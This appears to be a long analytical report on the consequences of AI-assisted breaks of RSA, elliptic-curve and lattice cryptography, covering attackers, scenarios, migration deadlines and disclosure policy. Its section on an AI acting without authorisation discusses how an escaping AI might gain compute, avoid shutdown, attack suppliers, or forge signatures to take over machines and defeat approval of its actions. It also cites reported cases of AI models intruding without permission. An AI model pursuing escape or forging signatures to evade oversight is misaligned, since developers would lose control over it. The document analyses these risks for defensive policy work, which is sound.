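Breaking a signature algorithm would be harder to hide, because the attacker has to send the forgery to someone, who may keep it. The cryptographer Marc Stevens examined Flame's forged certificate and worked out what kind of attack its makers had used.

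The table compares the routes of attack. The last two rows are hypothetical, because nobody is known to have such an attack on the main algorithms in use.

| Route | Cost | Scale | Chance of detection | How long it works | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a cryptographic library | Thousands of dollars to search one large program | Every device with the faulty version | Varies with the flaw | Until users install the update | Usually a software update |
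| Network intrusion | Median of $168 in AISI's undefended test | One organisation at a time, but AI can attack many in parallel | Fairly high: victims took a median of 14 days to notice, or 122 for espionage | Days to months, occasionally more than a year | Remove the intruder and close the way in |
| Deceiving an employee | A message or phone call | One person at a time, but AI can contact thousands | High once money goes missing | Often a single use | Better checks, but no complete fix |
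| Break of a key exchange | Unknown, and could range from cents to millions of dollars per key | All the traffic that the attacker can copy and afford to decrypt | Very low | Until users replace the algorithm, and indefinitely for recordings | Years of replacement; none for recordings |
| Break of a signature algorithm | Unknown | Everyone whose software accepts the algorithm | Moderate, because victims receive the forgery | Until software stops accepting the algorithm | Years of replacement |

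The detection times come from Kutscher. The espionage figure also applies to North Korean workers who got jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

### A criminal group

Breaking a key exchange would be of little extra use to most criminals. Nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's data involved ransomware. In these attacks, criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. To do that, they need control of the company's computers, which they don't get directly from reading its traffic. Most criminals also have no way to copy traffic from major cables.

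Cost is also an obstacle. The median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875, and 69 percent of victims didn't pay. A gang that spent $100,000 on computing time to break each key would lose money on most victims, and a phone call might have worked just as well.

Cryptocurrency is the big exception. The owner of a bitcoin proves ownership with an elliptic-curve signature, and no bank can reverse a transfer. A thief who could calculate the owner's private key from their public key could take the coins without deceiving the owner or breaking into a computer. Breaking the mathematics would therefore help a thief a lot, at least until the theft destroyed confidence in the currency and the coins lost their value.

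### An intelligence service

Intelligence services would gain the most from breaking the mathematics. They can already copy traffic on a large scale, can afford expensive computations, and want to read other people's messages for years without anyone knowing.

Intelligence services' present methods are effective but risky. Kutscher describes spies who take over routers and VPN equipment, where security software typically can't run, and capture passwords and other unencrypted data passing through. Some stayed for nearly 400 days. But victims eventually find them, and the service then loses its access and may face a diplomatic row. A service that could decrypt traffic passively would avoid both problems.

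An intelligence service that could break the encryption would still want to break into computers, because many secrets never travel over a network. A break would also be of little use against a target whose communications the service couldn't copy. The NSA has a long record of getting around encryption, but it may well have chosen those methods because it couldn't break the algorithms, so the record doesn't show that a break would be useless to it.

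### An AI acting without authorisation

An AI trying to escape its developers' control would probably want computing power, money and a way to avoid being shut down. Exploiting software flaws and deceiving people look like much easier ways to get these than breaking the mathematics of cryptography. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so without a mathematical break, and AISI found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models. An AI trying to escape would also have no obvious way to copy other people's traffic, so breaking a key exchange would add little at first.

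Developing a new attack could also expose an AI to detection. Claude's work on weakened AES took days and produced a billion tokens, and a laboratory might notice if one of its models did that much unexplained work. But an AI that its laboratory had asked to do cryptanalysis would have a legitimate reason for the work, and might find a usable attack while doing it.

Forged signatures would be more useful to an AI. Computers install updates because the manufacturer has signed them, so an AI that could forge the manufacturer's signature might gain control of millions of machines with a single file, provided it could also get the file to them. It could try to steal the manufacturer's signing key instead, but careful companies keep such keys in special hardware that signs files without releasing the key. If developers used similar signatures to approve an AI's actions, a forgery could also defeat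 that safeguard.

I think the writers who leave codebreaking out of their scenarios are mostly right about AI systems in 2026. They may be less right in future, because the appeal of codebreaking depends on how easy the other attacks are. If AI helps developers find most of their bugs and prove their programs correct, as Google DeepMind's agents did for parts of Signal, attackers will have fewer ways around the cryptography. Breaking the mathematics would then become more attractive, even if it were no easier than before.

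### Recorded diplomatic traffic

In a hypothetical case, a foreign ministry exchanged messages with its embassies in 2021 over connections protected by X25519 and AES, and a rival intelligence service copied all the encrypted traffic from a cable. The ministry's and embassies' computers discarded their secret keys when each connection ended, and the ministry has since destroyed its copies of the messages and replaced the computers.

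No cheaper attack will recover those messages now. The rival could break into the ministry's new computers or bribe a diplomat, but neither has a copy. Encryption is the only remaining barrier. If somebody found a fast attack on elliptic curves, the rival could work out the secret numbers, derive the AES keys from them and read every message without breaking AES.

How much the rival could read would depend on the cost per key. If 200 embassies each made 50 connections a day for five years, there would be 18.25 million connections, each with its own key. At $10 per key, the rival could read everything for about $183 million, which a large intelligence service could afford. At $10,000 per key, it would need about $183 billion, more than the United States spends on intelligence in a year. At that price, the service would have to pick out the most promising connections, perhaps those made during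 a crisis.

The ministry could have prevented this particular attack by sending secret AES keys to the embassies by courier in advance, because the recordings would then contain no public key exchange for the rival to break. Combining X25519 with ML-KEM would also have protected the recordings.

Governments have long had good reason to want the ability to read encrypted messages. The lecture slides *Turing and the Growth of Cryptography* note that the use of cryptography soared during the First World War because radio let the enemy intercept every message. In 1917 Britain deciphered the Zimmermann Telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. According to the slides, this made American entry into the war inevitable. Many historians would give Germany's submarine campaign at least as much credit, but the deciphered telegram clearly had a large effect.

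Yet intelligence agencies have also used a bypass to read diplomatic traffic. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. They rigged many of the machines and read the customers' messages for decades. This had most of the advantages of a mathematical break, including secrecy and scale, but it only worked on customers who bought the rigged machines. The rival could read the recordings from 2021 this way only if it had rigged the ministry's equipment before the ministry used it.

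### A company mailbox

Suppose a criminal wants a company to pay a fake invoice. He needs to read old emails to learn how the company's suppliers write, and to send a message from an employee's account. The company's email provider encrypts messages as they cross the internet, but its servers can read them to run searches and filter spam. The employee's laptop and phone can read them too.

The criminal can phone the employee, pretend to work for the IT department and talk him into giving up his login. If this works, the criminal can read years of the employee's email and reply as him. The criminal could also look for a flaw in the company's network or buy a stolen password.

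Even if the criminal could break the key exchange, he would first have to find a way to copy the company's traffic. He could then read new messages as they passed and perhaps capture the employee's login, but getting into the mailbox this way would have taken far more work than the phone call. An intelligence service that already had a copy of the traffic might prefer the break because it would be harder to detect, but the criminal only needs to stay hidden until the company pays.

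Even here, better security could make breaking the mathematics more useful to a criminal. The NCSC advises organisations to replace passwords with passkeys, which are private keys stored on a person's phone or computer. At login, the device signs a fresh challenge from the website, so the employee has no password to give away over the phone. This removes one of the criminal's easiest methods, but login then depends on a digital signature, and an attacker who could forge that signature could open the mailbox without deceiving anyone.

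## How much damage a break would do before systems could change

The damage from a practical break would depend on which algorithm was broken, how much the attack cost and who had the method, and also on whether users already had a replacement installed.

A high cost per key protects encryption better than it protects signatures. An attacker who wants to read many connections has to pay for each key, but one who breaks a single software company's signing key can forge as many updates as he likes. Many governments could afford to break one such key, even at $10 million.

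If somebody published an attack, anyone with enough computing power could use it, so the worst harm would probably come before most defenders could react. An intelligence service with a secret attack would reach fewer victims, but those victims would have no reason to change their systems, and the spying could go on for years.

### Recorded messages and forged signatures

Replacing an algorithm protects only what people send afterwards, because nobody can re-encrypt the copies an eavesdropper has already saved. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If an agency replaces its key-exchange algorithm at the end of 2030, and its messages have to stay secret for 20 years, the old algorithm has to remain unbroken until the end of 2050.

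A forged signature works only if somebody accepts it, so defenders can stop new forgeries by setting their software to reject the broken algorithm. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and issued a false certificate for Google. Spies used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days after the false certificate was discovered, but that could not protect the emails the spies had already read.

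Rejecting forgeries doesn't undo the harm they already caused. Malicious software that arrived as a forged update stays on the computer, and a thief who forges a cryptocurrency transfer keeps the coins. Old signatures also become worthless as evidence, because someone could forge a signed contract that appears to date from 2019. Archivists can prevent this by recording the hashes of genuine documents with a trusted timestamping service before the break, as long as the service's own signatures remain secure.

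### RSA falls to ordinary computers

Suppose somebody finds a way to break 2048-bit RSA keys in an ordinary data centre, while elliptic curves and lattices remain secure.

Most new web traffic would stay confidential, because browsers and websites now agree on keys using X25519 or ML-KEM. Recordings of older traffic would be in more danger. Until the mid-2010s, many browsers chose a secret and sent it to the website encrypted under the site's RSA key. Sites often kept the same key for a year or more, so factoring one number would let an attacker decrypt every such connection recorded in that time. Much encrypted email still works similarly.

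The main danger to the web would be impersonation. Browsers trust more than a hundred root certificates, many of which use RSA, and almost any of them can be used to certify any website. An attacker who broke RSA could therefore forge a certificate for a bank even if the bank's own certificate used elliptic curves. Chrome and Safari offer some protection by requiring proof that a certificate appears in public logs. The main logs sign this proof with elliptic curves, so an attacker who had broken only RSA would have to submit the forgery to a log, where the bank could see it. Many other programs don't require this proof.

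Websites could switch to elliptic-curve certificates fairly quickly, since all current browsers accept them. Since March 2026, new web certificates have been valid for at most 200 days, so site owners are used to renewing them. Browser makers would find it harder to remove RSA root certificates, because many older sites and devices depend on them.

Longer keys are another possible stopgap. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA suggested in guidance published on 2 December that systems that can't yet upgrade might use larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA. Breaking such a key with the best published attack takes about 65,000 times as much work as breaking a 2,048-bit one. But with an attack that took n^3 steps for an n-bit key, it would take only 3.4 times as much. Longer keys would therefore help against a modest improvement in factoring but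 not against a breakthrough.

The damage would last longest in equipment that can't be updated to reject RSA. Many devices check the first program they run at startup with a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the NSA considers these keys, and the signatures on built-in software, particularly hard to update. An attacker who broke the manufacturer's key could put his own software on such a device until the owner replaced the device. The NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

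### Structured lattices fail after the migration

Suppose that by 2036 most organisations have moved to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and somebody finds a practical attack on both that runs on ordinary computers.

If ML-KEM and ML-DSA were broken in 2026, most web users would be fairly safe, because browsers generally combine ML-KEM with X25519 and few systems depend on ML-DSA. By 2036, the damage would depend on how many organisations had kept the older algorithm alongside the new one. An attacker could read new and recorded traffic that used ML-KEM alone. To read traffic that used both algorithms, the attacker would also need a quantum computer large enough to break X25519.

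A combination like this, called a hybrid, may only postpone the damage, but that can be enough. If a company's plans have to stay secret for five years and the quantum computer arrives in ten, the company loses nothing. But diplomatic messages sent the same day might still be sensitive then.

American national security systems could be among the most exposed. The NSA's approved set of algorithms, CNSA 2.0, uses two lattice-based algorithms, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for most signatures, and doesn't require a hybrid with an older algorithm. It also approves hash-based signatures for firmware, so an attack on lattices wouldn't necessarily let anyone forge firmware.

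Hybrid key exchange also doesn't help if an impostor can pass as the other party. NEC and IBM Japan recently combined post-quantum key exchange with quantum key distribution, which uses the physics of light to detect eavesdroppers. But the two ends still identified each other with ML-DSA signatures, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. An attacker who could forge those signatures could pose as each side to the other and agree on a separate key with each.

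AES and hash functions would survive a lattice break, and so would the hash-based signature standard SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA is an awkward stopgap because its signatures are large. The smallest is 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and about 64 for ECDSA. A website's handshake typically contains about five signatures, which would total about 39 kilobytes with SLH-DSA instead of 12 with ML-DSA. This would slow connections, but most people could still use the web.

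Key exchange would be harder to secure again. HQC and unstructured lattice schemes might remain secure, but they would help immediately only if vendors had already built them into their products. Otherwise people would have to fall back on elliptic curves, which would be safe only if nobody had a large quantum computer.

None of this is a good reason to stay with RSA. Companies that stop migrating will keep relying on methods that take far fewer quantum resources to break, as Daniele Micciancio of CIRG pointed out, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, also a CIRG member, advised organisations to choose the highest security level their applications can support and warned that premature changes could do more harm than good, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. IBM helped develop both standards, so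 he has a stake in their success, but his warning is sensible because a hurried switch to a less familiar algorithm could easily introduce bugs.

### All public-key encryption fails

In the worst of the three cases, strangers would lose every practical way to agree on a key in public, as in Minicrypt. Hybrid schemes wouldn't help, because the attacker could break both halves. If the attack took little computation, anyone with a recording of an old connection could read it, whichever key exchange it had used.

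AES would still work for people who already shared a key that had been set up without public-key encryption. SIM cards and many bank cards contain such keys. Two phones that have exchanged messages for years also share keys, but those were set up using public-key encryption, so an eavesdropper who had recorded all their traffic from the start could work out the keys.

Hash-based signatures would survive, so companies could still sign software. The AI Frontiers commentator adds that people could still use cryptocurrencies. But Bitcoin and Ethereum rely on elliptic-curve signatures, which might well fail along with the key exchanges, so both would have to change signature schemes first.

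Private messaging would become much less convenient. Two people could meet and exchange a key by scanning a code on each other's phones, but to start a secure conversation with only a username or phone number, they would now have to trust somebody else to supply the key.

For the open web, the commentator proposes a trusted intermediary that hands out keys. Each customer would get a secret key on a physical card, much like a SIM, and each website would also share a key with the intermediary. When a customer opened her bank's website, the intermediary would create a new key for the visit and send it to her and the bank, encrypting each copy under the key it shared with the recipient. She and the bank could then use AES as they do now. With an intermediary, a million customers and a thousand websites would need only about a million shared keys, instead of the billion they would need if they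 shared keys directly.

People would lose much of their privacy. The intermediary could read everything, send false messages in a customer's name, and see which websites each person visited. A government could order it to decrypt messages, check people's identity or age, or cut somebody off from the secure web. The commentator compares this to the Clipper chip, an American government proposal from the 1990s for encrypted telephones whose keys the government would hold. Few people adopted the chip, partly because they could use public-key encryption to send messages the government couldn't read, an option they wouldn't have in Minicrypt.

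Splitting the job between several providers would reduce the danger. The customer's computer could choose the key, divide it into five pieces, and send each piece through a different provider. Any three pieces could rebuild the key, but two would reveal nothing. Two providers could go offline without interrupting the connection, and a spy would have to corrupt three to read it. If the providers were in different countries, no single government could compel enough of them. But users would still have to trust that no three would cooperate, whereas today's end-to-end encryption doesn't require them to trust any provider.

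The commentator wants standards bodies and browser makers to build this system now, in case people need it. The risk is that governments might find uses for it while public-key encryption still works. It would be safer to combine the providers' key with one from an ordinary public-key exchange. The providers could then read messages only if the public-key algorithms failed, although they would still learn who was talking to whom. Governments and companies with very sensitive traffic could start doing this on a small scale without waiting for the whole web.

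### Migration speed and deadlines

AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to reach most systems. The hash function SHA-1 has taken even longer to remove. Researchers published a theoretical break in 2005, but the main browsers didn't stop accepting SHA-1 certificates until 2017, the same year other researchers demonstrated a practical attack. NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to remove it completely.

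Post-quantum key exchange has spread much faster on the web. In late October 2025, about 14 months after NIST published the standard, Cloudflare announced that most of the human traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key exchange. By spring 2026 the share was over 65 percent. A few companies make the main browsers and run much of the equipment behind large websites, so they could switch on the new key exchange for millions of people without users having to do anything.

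That figure can overstate progress. It leaves out automated traffic, email and companies' internal networks. It also covers only key exchange, and the switch to new signatures has barely begun. Many organisations also have to update each application and device separately, because each has its own cryptography. Others are making little effort. Jeffrey Hoffstein of Brown University, who helped pioneer lattice cryptography, told AFP that when he urges banks to switch, "all one gets back is a big yawn", The Standard reports.

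The most important American deadlines for civilian agencies come from *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June. The order sets a 2030 deadline only for systems that the government classes as high-value or high-impact, with an extra year for digital signatures. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, incorrectly describes it as moving the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. MeriTalk reports that a separate budget office memo asks agencies to move their remaining systems by 2035, taking into account the risk and which products are available.

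| Who | What should change | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| US civilian agencies | Key exchange in high-value and high-impact systems | End of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |
| UK organisations | Have an initial plan | 2028 |
| UK organisations | High-priority systems | 2031 |
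| UK organisations | All systems | 2035 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |

The British dates are recommendations from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Cryptocurrency developers have to persuade their users to accept a change, which can take years. The Block reported that Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, told followers the Ethereum Foundation now aimed to secure the currency's base system by mid-2028, earlier than it had planned.

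These deadlines reduce the damage from a future break of RSA or elliptic curves, but they make organisations more dependent on structured lattices. They would hardly help if no form of public-key encryption were secure.

Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system around it, would shorten the time between news of a break and the repair in the first two cases. The NSA advises operators to list where they use cryptography and to buy equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. But agility can't protect old recordings, and it is useless without a sound algorithm to switch to. Keeping several algorithms available also lets an attacker try to trick two machines into choosing the weakest, so owners have to turn off broken ones.

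### How governments responded

The June executive order bases its deadlines on the threat from quantum computers and doesn't mention AI. It also tells NIST to complete a trial migration of some of its own systems by the end of 2027, and asks for a rule requiring many government contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the American government linked the migration to AI. In a joint statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but they still asked industry to upgrade quickly.

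The agencies' wording was unhelpfully vague and didn't name the companies, discoveries or algorithms. Anthropic's results fit the description, but Matishak and Martin note that the NSA referred to several companies and that its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. In that guidance, the NSA also told operators to find and remove several unapproved algorithms, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but didn't say that anyone had weakened them. A reader who had heard the RSA rumour could easily take this as a hint that it was true. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly.

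The NSA addressed its advisory mainly to operators and suppliers of national security systems, who already had to buy quantum-resistant products from 1 January. Otto reports that the agency also told them to modernise the systems that issue and check certificates, and to move to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures websites. This is good advice whether or not the NSA knows of an unpublished attack, so it isn't much evidence that one exists.

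British officials were calmer about Anthropic's papers. The NCSC said an attack would need resources far beyond any realistic future computer, and it left its migration dates unchanged. After the American warning, the NCSC advised acting urgently on migration, while its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended a measured approach for most users. In a blog post on 3 December 2026, *Cryptographic agility*, the agency warned that cryptography was developing faster than people were used to. Germany's cybersecurity agency told AFP it couldn't rule out AI undermining current encryption.

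In a short joint statement, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies supported the American agencies and said they were helping organisations and governments make the change. Several of them sell cloud services that customers may buy as part of the migration, but their support is useful because they also run many of the systems that have to change.

### What a finder can do with an attack

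Someone who finds a serious attack can publish it, warn some defenders privately first, or keep it secret. People who find software flaws commonly give developers 90 days to fix them. Ninety days' warning of an attack on RSA would let browser makers and large websites do a lot, but it would be far too little time to replace equipment with built-in keys.

A longer delay would probably fail because too many people would have to know. Anthropic shared drafts of its lattice papers with outside cryptographers and the American government, and rumours were spreading publicly before it released them. If a result with no immediate effect on users was that hard to keep quiet, an attack on RSA would be much harder to conceal.

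Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne criticised Anthropic for keeping its result secret for so long when it had no immediate implications for security. The delay gave CIRG time to prepare an assessment, which helped to calm people once the papers came out. But Anthropic could have said during the rumour that its result didn't affect RSA, without revealing anything else. If a laboratory routinely makes such denials, though, people will take its silence about a later rumour as confirmation.

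A finder could also prove that an attack exists without explaining it, by publishing the factors of a well-known 2048-bit challenge number. Defenders would then know they had to move immediately, but rivals would also know that a method existed and would use their own models to look for it.

Keeping the attack secret has its own dangers. CBS News notes that thieves might steal a new algorithm from a laboratory. Another laboratory might also find it independently, just as OpenAI and Anthropic both proved in November that VP differs from VNP. The AI Frontiers commentator fears that a government would swear the laboratory to secrecy so that its own spies could use the attack. No public evidence suggests that this has happened, but there would be little if the secret had been kept.

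An AI laboratory can also choose not to research ways to break encryption. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told the company's researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Standard attributes this to the technology publication The Information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* (2026) describes a restriction on using the models to explore mathematical problems relevant to breaking encryption. OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed the instruction, so its exact scope is unclear.

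If the report is accurate, the policy makes OpenAI less likely to have a dangerous secret that someone could steal. But it also means OpenAI does less to find weak algorithms before people adopt them, and it doesn't bind other laboratories or governments. A company also can't easily separate cryptanalysis from the rest of mathematics. For example, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices.

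Hours before Anthropic released its papers, two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials on whether advanced models could break encryption. Bill Wright, who handles government affairs for the data storage company Everpure, told MeriTalk that the request showed the need for a formal, government-wide process for evaluating and disclosing weaknesses that AI finds. Such a process could give a laboratory clear instructions before it finds an attack. It would also need rules on whether an intelligence agency may delay publication, and for how long.

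## What evidence should raise or lower the estimate

How much to spend on preparing for a practical break depends partly on how likely one is. Hardly anyone has published a probability for a break on ordinary computers, and most forecasts that look relevant are about quantum computers.

### Forecasts and safety thresholds

In June 2025, 136 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm* predicted that a quantum computer would first factor one of the RSA challenge numbers in March 2035. The betting site Polymarket has a contract on whether a quantum computer will derive the private key of a Bitcoin address by the start of 2028. It traded at 21 cents on the dollar in June 2026, according to the tracker Orrery. The contract covers only quantum computers, so an AI-discovered method of emptying Bitcoin wallets with a laptop would not count as a break.

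Manifold's play-money market *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2030?* stood at 12 percent in May 2026. Any factoring method counts, quantum or not. Manifold's *Will the prime factors of RSA-1024 be known by 2030?* stood at 21 percent in March. Together the prices imply that if RSA-1024 is factored by then, RSA-2048 is more likely than not to be factored too. This suggests that traders expected a quantum computer or a mathematical breakthrough rather than continued use of the number field sieve, which needs about a billion times as much work for RSA-2048 as for RSA-1024. The prices don't show which of the two they expected, and only a few dozen people had traded in either market.

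The closest thing to a forecast of a non-quantum break in encryption is the Manifold market *Will there be an “overnight” math revolution*. In November 2025, when it had 41 traders, it gave a 15 percent chance by 2028. Its creator said in the comments that building a quantum computer wasn't the point and that the end of RSA would count. But a much better encryption method might also have counted, so it is unclear how much of the 15 percent reflects the chance of a break.

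Technical people have made unqualified predictions in both directions. The programmer George Hotz wrote in *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* (2026) that it is "just a matter of time" before AI finds a fast way to factor. He argued that existing methods already use some of the problem's structure and that AI only has to find a little more. He also believes that ordinary computers can do quickly whatever quantum computers can, which would make elliptic-curve cryptography breakable as well as RSA. Most theorists disagree, and his main reason was that he couldn't believe exotic hardware would make such a difference. He contrasted factoring with logic puzzles like 3-SAT, which he thought might have no structure to exploit. Seven months later AI found a faster method for 3-SAT, which supports his view of what AI can do but weakens his judgment about which problems are hard.

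Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography's Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) quotes Charles Guillemet of Ledger predicting the opposite, that no cryptanalysis will break RSA or elliptic curves at real-world sizes on an ordinary computer. Neither man gave a probability. The Block reported that in late November the Ethereum Foundation doubled its protocol security team and called AI a more urgent risk than quantum computing. That risk includes ordinary software bugs, though, so we can't infer from the decision how likely the foundation thinks a mathematical break is.

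The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The cyber thresholds in the 2025 versions didn't mention cryptanalysis. OpenAI's highest level was for a model that could, without human help, build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Google DeepMind's threshold was for a model that gave enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but hadn't set a fixed threshold.

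A model that found a method for breaking RSA could cross OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's threshold because of what attackers did with the method. But the model might find it through pure mathematics, without hacking any computer, so evaluators who test for hacking could easily miss this ability.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, came out in February, before Anthropic's first attacks. Its coverage of cyberattacks is mostly about finding software flaws and writing malicious code, and it has no separate section on cryptanalysis. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* classifies the July attacks as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because they had harmed nobody. An AI system wrote the entry, which carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The entry's reasoning is also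 poor, because it treats the results as a sign that AI and quantum computers could together break Bitcoin, which uses neither HAWK nor seven-round AES.

### Choosing a comparison group

The past failure rate of cryptographic algorithms is a natural starting point in the absence of a good forecast, but it depends heavily on which algorithms one counts.

| Group | Number | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
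| Complete entries in NIST's post-quantum contest, 2017 | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Entries that NIST advanced to the second round, 2019 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Schemes in the third round, 2020 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Signature schemes in the third round of the newer contest, May 2026 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Schemes that NIST chose from the first contest | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Public-key families in wide use since the 1990s | 3 | 0 | 0% |

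The first two counts are Bernstein's, from 2023. The three third-round failures were SIKE and the signature schemes Rainbow and GeMSS, and the newer contest's failure was HAWK. "Broken" here includes both theoretical and practical breaks. The three families in the last row are RSA, the older form of Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves. Attackers can break short keys in the first two, but nobody has published a practical attack on any of the three at the sizes that standards bodies now recommend.

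Ciphers and hash functions have a worse record than the arguments about their messy design would suggest. Among nine of the best-known, cryptographers found practical mathematical attacks on four: RC4, A5/1 (which encrypted GSM phone calls), MD5 and SHA-1. All four were designed between 1987 and 1995, when designers knew less. The other five are DES, triple DES, AES, SHA-2 and ChaCha20. DES had a more basic problem, a 56-bit key that became short enough to guess.

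Long-standing algorithms look safe partly because people dropped the weak ones early. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key scheme in 1978, about a year after RSA appeared, and Adi Shamir broke it in 1982. Few people now remember it, so it doesn't count against the record of algorithms in wide use. An algorithm that has survived decades of attacks is still a safer choice than a new one, but this process selects for resistance to human attackers.

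RSA has survived for 49 years. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n years without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). For the next ten years that gives 10/60, or about 17 percent. The rule is too pessimistic here because it assumes that RSA had a 50 percent chance of failing in its first year. It also leaves out AI, which makes a failure more likely.

Someone who treats RSA as a typical contest entry might start at 20 percent or more, while someone who compares it with other long-standing public-key algorithms might start at 1 or 2 percent. ML-KEM belongs between the two groups, since its design dates only from 2017 but has passed a long review. The calculations below start from a 5 percent chance that, within ten years, AI does a substantial part of the work on a practical break of RSA, elliptic curves or ML-KEM on ordinary computers. This figure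 is an assumption used to show the method, not a measurement.

### Updating from 5 percent

Suppose a break occurs in 50 of 1,000 possible futures. A piece of evidence appears in 60 percent of those futures and 20 percent of the other 950, so it is three times as likely to appear if a break is coming. It therefore appears in 30 futures with a break and 190 without one. A reader who sees it should raise the estimate from 5 percent to 30 out of 220, or about 14 percent.

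The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by three gives 3 to 19, or about 14 percent again. The multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A spectacular result that would probably have appeared either way should therefore hardly change the estimate.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the estimate to 32 percent. But evidence is often less independent than it looks. In late November, a reader could have counted Aaronson's blog, a headline in *Nature* and a reply from Musk as three independent pieces of evidence, although much of the discussion probably stemmed from one unpublished lattice paper.

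### Which observations should matter most

The table ranks some possible observations by how far each should move a reader who starts at 5 percent. The ratios are rough judgements.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that all three problems are hard at the sizes in use | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| A new method factors a 1,536-bit challenge number on ordinary computers | 100 | 84% |
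| A program factors numbers 160,000 times faster than existing methods | 10 | 34% |
| Five years of intense, well-documented AI attacks fail | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| AI breaks another candidate | 1.3 | 6.4% |
| Models do better on a cryptanalysis benchmark | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| AI improves a theoretical limit on factoring without a practical speed-up | 1.05 | 5.2% |

#### A proof of hardness

A proof that rules out a fast attack would have to cover each problem separately, apply to typical keys as well as the worst cases, and give actual numbers of steps at the sizes in use. No one is close to such a proof, so it is the least likely evidence to appear, though it would have the largest effect on the estimate. Weaker results can add some confidence without ruling out a fast attack. Examples are the three Anthropic papers that, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers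 say* (Martin, 2026), support lattice-based encryption.

#### A practical attack on a mid-sized key

John D. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that RSA-260, an 862-bit number, has only about 74 bits of security. Scientific American described it as tiny compared with the numbers in modern cryptography. The next obvious target is RSA-1024, which a large data centre could probably factor with the existing sieve. Factoring it would set a new record but would be almost no evidence of a new method.

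Factoring a 1,536-bit number with the sieve would take about 3 million times as much work as factoring RSA-896, so the chips that took ten days on RSA-896 would need roughly 80,000 years. Somebody who published the factors would almost certainly have a new method or a quantum computer. Because anyone can multiply two primes together and pretend to have factored the result, the claim would be most convincing for RSA-1536, one of the original challenge numbers. The company that generated those numbers said it had destroyed the hard drive that held their factors.

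#### A large speed-up in factoring

A public test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms*, offers an earlier warning. Entrants submit a program that has up to 30 minutes to factor numbers, and it passes only if it is about 160,000 times faster than the best known method. Epoch AI gets this figure by multiplying allowances of 16 for running on several processor cores, 10 for errors in its estimates and 1,000 for a real improvement in the method. A program that used the full 30 minutes would have to factor a number that would take the best known method more than nine years on one core. The problem was still unsolved in late November 2026.

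A program could pass the test without being able to break RSA. A 160,000-fold speed-up removes about 17 bits of security, which would leave RSA-2048 with about 95 if the speed-up were the same at every size. The danger would come from a speed-up that grows with the size of the number, so the first check would be how the program performs on longer numbers. A program can also pass by beating a method that specialises in numbers with one small factor, which might not threaten RSA because its keys have two large factors of equal length. And the test can miss a breakthrough, because a method that is faster only on very long numbers may need more than half an hour to show its advantage.

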